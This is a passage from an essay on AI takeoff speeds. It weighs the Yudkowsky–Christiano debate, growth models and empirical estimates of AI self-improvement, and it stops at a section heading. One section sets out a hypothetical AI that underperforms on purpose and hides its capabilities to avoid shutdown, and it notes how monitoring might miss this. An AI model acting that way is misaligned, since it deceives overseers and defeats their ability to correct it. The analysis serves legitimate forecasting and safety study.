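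The sceptics' own examples support the same point. Tyler traces the intelligence explosion back to the first brains, and quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that the largest nervous systems doubled in size every fifteen million years, while the processing power of robot controllers doubles every year or two. Even if this is a single process, its pace has increased about ten-million-fold. Shalizi places the Singularity in the past, in the Industrial Revolution, and calls it a "profoundly dis-orienting transformation". If that was a case of civilisation improving itself, then such self-improvement can produce a transformation that some people would call a Singularity. The next one may be just as sudden to the people who live through it, even if the precedent makes it less strange to historians.

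Some sceptics answer that AI research cannot advance much faster than everything else. Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, imagines a million times as many agents writing better software. They would soon run short of hardware and energy, and would then have to improve the whole economy, which is what nearly everyone is doing already. Vinding therefore treats the question of whether intelligence can explode as a question about whether the economy can. He accepts that the economy's growth rate has risen sharply in the past, but thinks recent trends in economic growth and hardware give some reason to doubt that it will do so again. This is a better answer than pointing out that a loop exists, because it explains why the loop might stay slow. But it depends on how much the agents could achieve before they ran short. If they made AI run a thousand times more efficiently on existing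 chips, the shortage would come too late to prevent a shock.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that there may be a series of transformations rather than one. They define superintelligence as far beyond the ability of any individual. As a rough guide, such a system would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem with 2010 technology, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time. Machines that match one person would still be far from superintelligence, and society would change before they reached it. The size of that gap doesn't determine how long it would take to close. Genewein and colleagues think self-improvement might fizzle out fairly quickly or accelerate sharply, and that nobody yet understands it well enough to say which.

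### Whether many minds can replace a better one

The arguments so far treat an AI as equivalent to some number of people, but critics doubt that this is always possible. In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5*, Hall describes their worry that AIs might be to us as we are to dogs, and a pack of dogs would never discover relativity. A reader of Overcoming Bias suggested that a group of ordinary people with access to Google could do well on the vocabulary section of an IQ test. The reader doubted that the group could solve the harder visual puzzles, which require finding the rule behind a pattern, unless one member could solve them alone. If research sometimes depends on insights that a single mind must be clever enough to have, adding more ordinary researchers will not help, and an AI capable of those insights could outdo a very large institution.

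Hall replies that the worry rests on mixing up two kinds of intelligence. A person's IQ stays fairly stable through life, and scientists today are probably no cleverer on average than those of Galileo's time. The scientific community's knowledge and sophistication have grown instead. Hall borrows von Neumann's idea that machines above a critical level of complexity could build machines more complex than themselves. Dogs are below any such threshold for science, but people may already be above it. In that case, a self-improving AI would resemble a faster scientific community, and people could have understood anything it did "given enough centuries". In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, the philosopher Neil Levy also draws on cumulative culture to argue that, depending on the definition, a singularity is either less likely than people think or likely to come in a form that does not threaten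 us.

Hall supports his claim by observing that the scientific community could simulate any computer program, given time. This is true, but a person who carried out one step a second would need more than thirty years to reproduce a billion steps, which a processor completes in about a second. The people doing it also wouldn't have to understand the result. Each could do one part correctly, like the Sumerian scribe keeping one part of the accounts.

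Hall also says that AI would leave the graph of human progress unchanged except for the dates along the bottom. Those dates largely determine whether the change would seem sudden, even if they may matter little to what civilisation could eventually know. Hall imagines a machine made of 100,000 first-rate minds, each running at a hundred times human speed. In a year it would do as much thinking as those minds could do in a century at human speed. People would not find the results any easier to absorb in 2027 just because they might have reached them on their own by 2126.

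Evans and colleagues challenge the contrast between one better mind and many ordinary ones. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two AI models that work through a problem in writing before they answer, and found that the written reasoning often resembles a conversation in which different perspectives question and correct each other. When they strengthened this pattern, the models became more accurate on hard problems. Base models rewarded only for correct answers also became more conversational. If good reasoning is social even within one model, a better mind may partly be a better-organised group of perspectives.

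That would support their view that intelligence grows "like a city". But a group inside a machine would avoid some of the inefficiencies that Yudkowsky saw in human groups. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of management. They add that today's groups of AIs gain mostly from working in parallel and often specialise only superficially, so it is unclear how much they will benefit from the division of labour that helped humans so much. Evans and colleagues expect billions of people to work alongside hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. Human speed would limit such a society only in work that had to wait for a person.

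## The case for a fast rise without a break

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky that AI will probably speed up growth far beyond anything on record, but they disagree about the years before that happens. In his 2018 post *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms everything, someone will build one that is slightly worse and already changes a great deal. The strongest systems would therefore arrive in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening". *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes his guess that AI that could make the economy grow by 50% a year would come before AI that could make it grow by 100%, probably by years rather than months or decades.

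Christiano's argument is partly about incentives. If a firm could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, he argues, then six months earlier someone could almost certainly have profited by raising half as much to train an AI that could merely transform the world, because the profits in those six months would be enormous. Investors rarely ignore an opportunity like that, so he expects the weaker system to come first. In this debate, a fast takeoff is one in which little happens until very near the end, so on his view a slow takeoff means that AI has a larger effect sooner.

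### How slow is slow?

Christiano proposed the common test for a slow takeoff, which is that world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. AI Impacts, which researches questions about the future of AI, quotes this test along with a prediction that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one. Each doubling would give some warning of the next.

None of this is slow by historical standards. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists how long world output has taken to double since the year 0. The first doubling took a thousand years. The quickest took 15 years and ended in 1975, and more recent ones have taken 20 or more. To double in four years, the economy would have to grow by about 19% a year. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which criticises one of Christiano's arguments, points out that even his continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream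 view predicts. A takeoff could pass his test for being slow and still feel like a break to most people who lived through it.

The result of the test also depends heavily on how fast AI's share of the economy grows. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that this share might stay small until AI is nearly transformative. In the simplest case, described in a reply to the post, evidently by Christiano, AI does the same work as people and total output is the sum of the two. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the previous four years, AI output grows from about 1% to 100% of human output. Together with ordinary growth in human output, this slightly more than doubles the total, so the takeoff only just counts as slow.

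At higher rates of AI growth, the economy does not double over four years before it first doubles in one. If AI output quadruples every year and human output stays constant, the economy grows by only about half in the four years before its first one-year doubling. If AI output rises tenfold every year, the economy grows by only an eighth in those four years. Both takeoffs count as fast, even though AI output grows at a constant rate.

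The reply estimates that AI output was already more than tripling each year, but expects several things to slow the takeoff. One is that people and AI produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone. The reply raises the probability of a fast takeoff, as the test defines it, from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Almost all of that probability is on cases close to the boundary, with less than 10% on a near-instant leap. The best-known gradualist therefore thinks the economy might well fail his own test, but still thinks the sort of break Yudkowsky expects is unlikely.

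### The nearly critical pile

Yudkowsky replied to the post point by point, and he and Christiano then argued about it online in September 2021. Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first, but denied that this would make the change gradual. He gave the example of the first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction, built at the University of Chicago in 1942. He said there had been an almost critical pile before it, but only "one hour earlier."

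A nuclear pile's multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the current one. Yudkowsky contrasts a factor of 0.999 with one of 1.001. Starting from a million neutrons, the first pile has about 368,000 after a thousand generations and the second has 2.7 million. After ten thousand generations, the first has about 45 and the second has 22 billion. A 0.2% difference in the factor has left the second pile with nearly 500 million times as many neutrons as the first. This requires no jump, because the factor can pass smoothly through every value between 0.999 and 1.001.

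This calculation leaves out the background source of neutrons in a real pile. AI research has a similar source in human researchers, who keep supplying improvements whether or not the loop could sustain itself. Let the factor be the average number of further improvements that each improvement enables AI to find. If the factor is below 1, each human improvement eventually leads to a total of 1 ÷ (1 − factor) improvements, including the original.

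| Factor | Total improvements for each human one |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

On this simple model, AI would multiply the effect of human research tenfold while the loop was still well below the threshold, so anyone who measured the pace of research would have a warning. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had one too, because they measured the neutrons as they added each layer to the pile and worked out in advance when it would go critical.

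The warning is more useful if the factor rises slowly. If it rises by 0.1 a year, from 0.5 to 1, people have five years of visibly faster research, although much of the acceleration comes in the last year. If one new system takes it from 0.5 to above 1 in an afternoon, they have almost no warning. The generation time also matters, because a loop that takes months to complete cannot have its full effect in a day. The pile shows that a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect, but not how long AI would spend just below the threshold, which is what Yudkowsky and Christiano mainly disagree about.

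The writer Scott Alexander doubts that the comparison is helpful at all. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he says that nothing in AI corresponds to neutron decay, so any AI that can consistently improve itself is already critical in some sense. He imagines Elon Musk editing his own brain, with a first breakthrough that takes a year and raises his IQ by one point. The second might take longer, because he has already made the easiest discovery, or less time, because he is now slightly more intelligent. Chalmers faced the same uncertainty about returns. But rising difficulty can act like lost neutrons, and Chalmers's series of gains that halve each time behaves much like a pile with a factor of one half.

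In his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano said he expects AI to overtake human researchers when it improves itself roughly as fast as people improve it. He asked why this would happen only once AI could double its ability in ten seconds, when an AI that took a year could already match the human pace. He thinks AI will at some point double the speed of the whole field. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. If the intervals keep halving, they add up to no more than a year, however many there are. This is singular growth, so Christiano's smooth path can be extremely fast near the end.

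He expects the earlier stages to be visible because AI can take over research a little at a time. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander similarly supposes that Codex, an early coding assistant, does 1% of the work of creating a new AI, and that later systems might do 2%, 5% or 50% before one can do it all. He considers the objection that any AI able to do two-thirds of groundbreaking research could do all of it. He answers that there are probably laboratories where interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for some problems.

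Christiano allows for one kind of break. If people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day started, he thinks a sudden takeoff would be very likely. Even if the technology had improved smoothly the whole time, a change in law or management would bring several years' worth of acceleration at once.

### Is an almost-human AI almost as useful?

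Yudkowsky also denies that a design with 95% of the right ingredients will usually have even 10% of the impact. He points out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. His main example is the chimpanzee, which shares at least 95% of what he calls our "brain tech" but has never built a spaceship that got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

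Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to do science or make technology, so it could easily miss small changes that would have made them much better at both. AI developers should find such changes early because they are trying to make their systems useful. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales rise sharply once it does, but a company that cared about profit would have had salespeople from the start.

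This is a good reason not to assume that AI will repeat the step from chimpanzees to humans. Yudkowsky rightly replies that the step is still evidence about what is possible, because a fairly small change to a brain opened up fields from metallurgy to nuclear physics. Developers will make the easy improvements they know how to look for, but they may not know that a particular change would produce a new range of abilities until someone tries it. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* critically examines Christiano's reply and shifts only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, which seems about right for an argument from one case.

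Both men also appeal to past inventions, and they disagree about whether the Go program AlphaGo was a jump. Alexander, who ends up closer to Christiano, compares the situation to crossing a plateau that has sloped gently for a thousand miles. There may be a huge cliff just out of sight, but he would want more evidence to expect a cliff than to expect more of the same slope, even if the traveller had already passed three cliffs. His comparison supports a starting assumption, though, and a measurement of what AI adds to AI research should count for more.

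### Research effort and calendar time

Google DeepMind's safety plans rely on a version of gradualism. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps if inputs such as computing power and research effort increase fairly gradually. They explicitly set no limit on how fast capabilities might rise in calendar time, and they think it plausible that AI will automate research and development and start a runaway feedback loop.

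AI ability can rise steadily with research effort and still rise very fast over time. Suppose each unit of effort adds one point to an AI ability score. People supply one unit in the first year, and AI then raises the yearly effort to ten units in the second year and a hundred in the third. Ability plotted against total effort is a straight line, but the yearly gains are 1, 10 and 100 points, and the last looks like a break to anyone who checks once a year.

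Approximate continuity matters to Shah and colleagues because it lets them test their safety methods as AI improves. If each new system is only somewhat more capable than the last, developers can find the flaws in a method before they need it for a much stronger system. If AI jumped straight from current chatbots to making all human economic activity obsolete, they write, there would very likely be some major problem that nobody had foreseen, but progress does not appear to be that discontinuous.

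But acceleration would leave people very little time to notice a problem and respond. Shah and colleagues suggest that AI may have to take on more of the safety work itself, so that testing speeds up along with research. This could help a laboratory, if the AI doing the testing is trustworthy. It would help courts, legislatures and schools much less, because they run on terms and sessions of fixed length. A developer might correctly report that no system was a large advance on the last, while a minister returning after a month away found that the law no longer covered what the systems could do.

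### Where the observer stands

People also tend to notice some stages of a smooth process far more than others. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though nobody can measure it precisely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a third-tier journal about an improvement on some benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, the AI surpasses humans and all of society changes, even though the growth rate is the same.

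The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the Singularity, also thinks that how it looks depends on the observer. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* forecasts that AI will reach human level around 2029 and that humans and computers will essentially merge around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). He thinks growth will stay finite but look infinite from any limited perspective. He expects most people to add artificial parts to their brains gradually. If he is right, people who upgrade themselves would partly keep pace with the change and might never experience a break, while those who chose not to would see the same events very differently.

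Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that "the takeoff has started" and that so far it was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He expects that living through it will feel "impressive but manageable". He writes that technological progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but is one smooth curve.

Altman's description is accurate for exponential growth. Something that doubles every year will be 32 times its present size in five years, and five years ago it was about 3% of its present size. These ratios are the same in every year, so a steep climb ahead doesn't show that a break is near. But they stay the same only while the doubling time is constant. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the next five years look steeper every time one checks, while people still need about as long to learn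 a new trade. Maginative's *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring* describes a decade of research fitting into a year, then a month, then a week. Altman's argument gives little reason to think that such growth would feel manageable.

Altman's main evidence is the recent past. In a passage that Maginative reproduces, he asks readers to recall how "something close to AGI by 2025" would have sounded in 2020, and to compare that with what those five years were like. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) He has a point, since people do get used to things that once sounded extraordinary. But in those five years AI did relatively little of the research that produced better AI, so they are weak evidence of how a fast loop of self-improvement would feel. Altman had also watched the technology develop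 from inside a leading laboratory, and his company benefits if the public stays calm. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked him for publishing the essay but criticised it as an attempt to convince readers that everything would be fine when the default was "for everything to be not fine".

Other insiders find the change harder to take in. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote less than a year later about technology "being developed at breakneck speed". In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) said he was struggling with the question "how do I get my mind right with living through the singularity?" Clark and Altman both watched the technology develop from inside leading AI companies, so early knowledge does not guarantee that the change will feel gentle.

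### If an AI hides what it can do

These observers can all see roughly what AI is able to do. In a scenario he sets out on Yudkowsky's behalf, Alexander describes how they might lose sight of it. An AI that wants to destroy humanity has an IQ of 200, which doubles every six months, and it expects to need an IQ of 800 to build a superweapon. If people would switch it off once they knew how close it was, its best plan is to pretend to be less capable for a year. Its real IQ rises from 200 to 400 to 800 without a jump, but to people it seems to have stalled until the weapon appears.

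Regulation could also hide smooth progress. AI might be able to drive cars safely for years before governments allow it to, and until then the ability would barely show up in economic statistics. Yudkowsky thinks bureaucracy already causes most of the delay in getting a new vaccine to patients, so designing one in an hour instead of a day would make little difference. He expects world output to keep growing about 5% a year until an AI can ignore the rules and then kills everyone within seconds. In that case, Christiano's four-year doubling would never happen, even if the technology had improved smoothly.

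Yudkowsky adds that a small improvement in an AI's ability to deceive could completely change its behaviour. An AI that can hide only 95% of what its actions mean has good reason to behave well, because its operators would catch it if it didn't. Once it is certain it can hide everything, that reason disappears. He expects the operators of the weaker AI to see it avoiding bad actions and conclude that it was good.

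Christiano's basic argument applies here too. AIs that hide their abilities badly should come before AIs that hide them well, and developers would probably catch some of the early ones. Approximate continuity would also help, because developers who know roughly what a given amount of computing power and research usually produces should be suspicious of a system that falls well short of the trend. Shah and colleagues plan for possible deception by treating an AI as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring its work. These checks could fail if developers mistook a shortfall for an ordinary slowdown, or if the first system able to hide its abilities was already very good at it.

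## Whether the feedback loop can produce a break

Yudkowsky's nuclear pile and Christiano's shrinking doubling times are informal versions of a calculation that economists and computer scientists have tried to do more carefully. Most of them start from one equation. A is a measure of AI's ability, dA/dt is how much it rises per unit of time, and k and r are constants:

**dA/dt = k × A^r**

The exponent r represents how much an AI's present ability helps with the next improvement. When r is 0, present ability doesn't help, and ability rises by the same amount each year. When r is 1, an AI that is twice as able improves twice as fast, so growth is exponential. When r is above 1, doubling ability more than doubles the rate of improvement, and growth is singular. In every case, each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results, in years, when the first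 doubling takes one year.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | A straight line |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 | Slower than exponential |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.35 | Infinity after 3.4 years |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | Infinity after 2 years |

Crossing r = 1 may make little difference within a lifetime. When r is 1.01, each doubling takes only 0.7% less time than the last, and ability reaches infinity after 145 years. When r is 0.99, each doubling takes 0.7% more time than the last, and ability never reaches infinity. After ten years, ability has doubled 10.3 times in the first case and 9.7 in the second, a gap that a rough measure of ability could easily miss.

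### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, explains how researchers arrive at a value for r. They usually begin with a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

**dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)**

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers get only twice as much done. The exponent β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same number of researchers achieve half the percentage growth once technology is four times as advanced. With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows, and in Jones's model people have kept growth going by adding researchers.

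AI changes the model by supplying the researchers. Let A now be the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research a given chip can do, and let C be a fixed stock of chips. The supply of research labour is then L = C × A, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

**dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)**

Since δ and C are constant, this is the first equation again, with **r = 1 + λ − β**. Growth is singular if λ is greater than β. Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5. When efficiency doubles, the same chips supply twice as many automated researchers, who do about 62% more useful work. Each percentage gain in efficiency now takes about 41% more work, so the growth rate rises by about 15%. If λ were 0.4, the doubled workforce would do only 32% more work, and the growth rate would fall by about 7%.

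Ord points out that this is a model of a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the AI becomes more efficient to run without becoming more intelligent. He treats it as something like a lower bound, since a real AI could also work on its own intelligence. The model is closest to the argument about copies that undermined Hall's calculation, because that argument depended entirely on the number of researchers.

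### Rounds that take time

In the first equation, all growth faster than exponential is singular, meaning that ability reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this results from raising A to a fixed power. If dA/dt equals A × log A instead, ability eventually outgrows every exponential but never becomes infinite. The range between exponential and singular growth is narrow for such smooth equations, but much wider once the model includes the time that each round of improvement takes.

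If r is 2, k is 1 per year and ability starts at 2, the smooth equation reaches infinity in six months. If developers instead release one new system a year, and each system's ability equals the previous system's ability plus its square, the sequence runs 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. It grows extremely fast but never reaches infinity, because only a limited number of rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if the rounds get shorter, as long as they have some minimum length, even one second.

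Singular growth therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, and to do so quickly enough that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. Ord states this as a theorem. If Tₙ is the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ is the gain in ability from it, then:

**Ability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if Σ Tₙ is finite and Σ ΔAₙ is infinite.**

The lengths of all the rounds must add up to a finite time, while the gains must add up to more than any limit. Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after Zeno's paradoxes about infinitely many steps, and the second the boundlessness condition. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet the Zeno condition because they add up to two years, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on fail it, however large the gains, because their total eventually passes any number of years.

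Two of Ord's examples, with some numbers added, show that the theorem is a poor guide to what people would experience. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies ability by 2^A, where A is current ability. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after 25 months it is a number with 620 digits. This growth is not singular. In the second, the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to ability. This growth is singular, but it takes about a century to reach infinity. Ability rises by only 28 points in the first 25 years, so people who lived through both examples would call the first one the break.

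### Solomonoff's four years

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers, published a simple model of an intelligence explosion, which Ord uses to show the effect of shrinking generation times. In the model, human engineers double the speed of computers every two years until AI running on those computers takes over the engineering. The AI's first doubling also takes two years, but it makes the AI itself twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes half a year. The total time, 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, adds up to four years, at which point the computers' speed is infinite.

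Even if AI speeds up design, manufacturing still takes time. Ord thinks some lower limit on generation time is particularly likely. He notes that a loop in AI development can take decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology, months for a better way to train large models, or seconds for changes to the software around a model. The shortest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so he expects their gains to run out quickly unless the slower parts improve too.

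Suppose no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings still take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, and each later one takes three months, so speed then grows sixteenfold a year. With a one-month limit, speed eventually grows 4,096-fold a year. The table shows what an observer checking once a year would find, counting only completed doublings. The two columns with a limit are illustrative arithmetic, not part of Solomonoff's model.

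| Year | No limit | Three-month limit | One-month limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Infinity | 32 | 64 |
| 5 | – | 512 | 262,144 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 | 1.07 billion |

At the end of year 3, the annual observer has seen speed double in each of the last two years and would reasonably forecast 8 for year 4. The actual figure is 32 or 64. With the one-month limit, speed doubles twelve times in the following year, which would take twelve years at the pace of year 3. This looks like a jump to the annual observer, although no round more than doubled the speed. Someone who recorded every doubling would see the third one finish in month 42, after only six months, and would know half a year before the annual observer that something had changed.

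All three histories are identical up to month 45, although one goes to infinity three months later and the others settle into steady exponential growth. Ord concludes more generally that, unless researchers already know the form of the equation, measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth. Even a rising growth rate does not prove that growth is singular. If ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and continued in that pattern, it would still be finite at every date. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop with a reproduction number much like the multiplication factor of a nuclear pile. It finds that improvements can start to amplify one another before anyone can see an acceleration, and that progress can be rapid without any such amplification.

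Ord thinks a likely course begins with exponential growth at the pace of human research. The growth rate then climbs as AI shortens the rounds, settles at a much higher level once they cannot get shorter, and eventually falls as ability approaches some ceiling. This is a change of pace, and singular growth would describe only part of the climb. Whether it seemed like a break would depend mainly on how long the climb took. With the one-month limit, the doubling time falls from a year to a month in less than twelve months.

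### How strong the feedback is

Estimates of the feedback usually give λ ÷ β rather than r. This ratio is above 1 whenever r is. It is easier to measure because it equals the growth rate of AI's efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. A ratio of 2 means that efficiency doubles twice each time research effort doubles.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate with several earlier ones. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave a range in 2025, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden followed with an estimate from computer vision. Ege Erdil and colleagues had studied computer chess. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill looked at several types of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

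| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times of software efficiency | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

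In this model, each doubling of the total research done so far, not counting duplicated work, multiplies the growth rate by 2^(ratio − 1). With each doubling, growth becomes eight times as fast at the top of Eth and Davidson's range, 5% faster at Tadepalli's central value, and 11% slower at the central value for chess. The published figures therefore allow for anything from explosive acceleration to a gradual slowdown, and several of the central values are close enough to 1 that the growth rate would change little for some time. Ho and Whitfill call for experiments because, they say, their own measures of research effort and results are very imperfect.

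Tadepalli also thinks the ratio is incomplete. In the usual model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Sceptics and advocates of a sudden break had already disagreed about whether many minds can replace a better one. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks. AI must become able to do a growing share of them, because the tasks that still need people would otherwise limit overall progress. It must also do more work per chip on the tasks it can already do, or the same chips will have to cover more and more tasks.

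To estimate the first kind of progress, Tadepalli uses data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, on the length of the tasks that AI can complete. This gives a return of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, and again anything above 1 is enough. The return on efficiency is the 1.07 in the table. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% probability of an explosion, because the ranges were chosen to span the published evidence. A more useful result is that the outcome depends heavily on the speed of efficiency progress. None of the cases in the slowest fifth led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

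### The economists' threshold

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) look for the point at which AI progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added more researchers or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. On their figures, doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the score. They also assume that doubling research effort doubles efficiency, which is a ratio of 1 in the table above. The loop can therefore sustain an acceleration only if a 4.5-point gain more than doubles research effort, which works out at about 15% more effort for each point.

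They have almost no direct evidence of how much effort a point adds, so they make a rough estimate from Anthropic's experience. Its model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is about 9% a point, well below the threshold. The engineers would have had to become roughly ten times as productive to reach it.

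Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the engineers had only doubled their productivity, the gain would be about 4% per point. The threshold is also uncertain. If the ratio is Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, 1.89, rather than 1, the threshold falls to about 8%, just below the 9% estimate. The paper's conclusion that AI is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration therefore depends on a ratio that nobody knows to within a factor of two. That conclusion also describes an average over a period in which the effect of each point was probably rising.

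Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who both worked on the paper, call its calibration "very loose" in a note for METR. They list several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and say they cannot rule out an extended, rapid acceleration.

### Chips, data and friction

Computing power for experiments may be the most important of these bottlenecks. AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, so if a laboratory had a thousand times as many researchers and the same number of chips, each researcher would have a thousandth of the computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to the final training of its models, and that most of the rest went to experiments.

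How far this would slow the loop depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their main model suggests that thinking is a good substitute, so a laboratory with more researchers and no more chips could still make much faster progress. Their second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, suggests that thinking is hardly a substitute at all. Whitfill and Wu say their data are limited. Tadepalli's model does not settle the question either, because it counts the chips that run automated researchers but not those needed for experiments and training.

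Researchers may find ways around a shortage of chips. They can run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully, or stop the unpromising ones early, and a very able AI might be much better at this than people. But some improvements may appear only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that better algorithms have helped large models more than small ones. In the most extreme case they consider, algorithms too advanced for existing computers to exploit add nothing until somebody builds larger computers.

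Data could also be a limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. Filtering bad text out of a training set helps once, but developers can keep building new exercises for AI to practise on, and AI could help design them. Other researchers they cite think that most algorithmic improvements let a model learn more from the same data. If so, a data shortage would matter less.

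The loop could also speed up and then stall, because AI might improve only some parts of the process and leave the kind of bottleneck Thorstad described. For example, if software already gets 50% of the possible work out of a chip, better software can at most double the chip's output. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and think AI's uneven abilities are likely to cause them. They also think AI is more likely to accelerate soon in areas where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming, than in everything at once. People in those fields could then experience a break that hardly anyone else noticed.

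Money can ease some of these limits. A more able AI earns more, so its owner can buy more chips and data. This strengthens the loop but makes it depend on factories, power supplies and customers, which is Vinding's point about the whole economy having to grow. Political opposition can also slow it. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

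The AI researcher Nathan Lambert puts more weight on obstacles inside the laboratories. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he agrees that AI has become central to its own development, but expects each round to lose so much to friction that progress will, in retrospect, look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. His first reason is that AI is best at research with a single number to improve. A lower error rate in a test does not always make a model more useful, and he finds that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from the last 1% to 3% of performance. When he was a doctoral student, software that automatically searched for better model designs caused great excitement but never changed his job.

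His second reason is that adding more agents brings diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents working in parallel. Some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to propose the same solutions. In terms of Jones's model, Lambert thinks λ is small. If it were 0.2, a thousand times as many agents would get only about four times as much done. His last reason is that people will continue to decide which projects get the chips, although he calls this a smaller obstacle.

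Lambert's detailed account of the work explains why a large increase in agents might produce a disappointing increase in progress, but it is weaker as a forecast. The limit on how many tasks a person can delegate matters only while people do the delegating. He expects AI managers to have the same problem, but doesn't show that it would begin at a similar number of tasks. He also doesn't say on what scale the line would be straight, and Ord notes that its shape depends on the scale. Lambert himself still expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years.

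### A large speed-up when r is below 1

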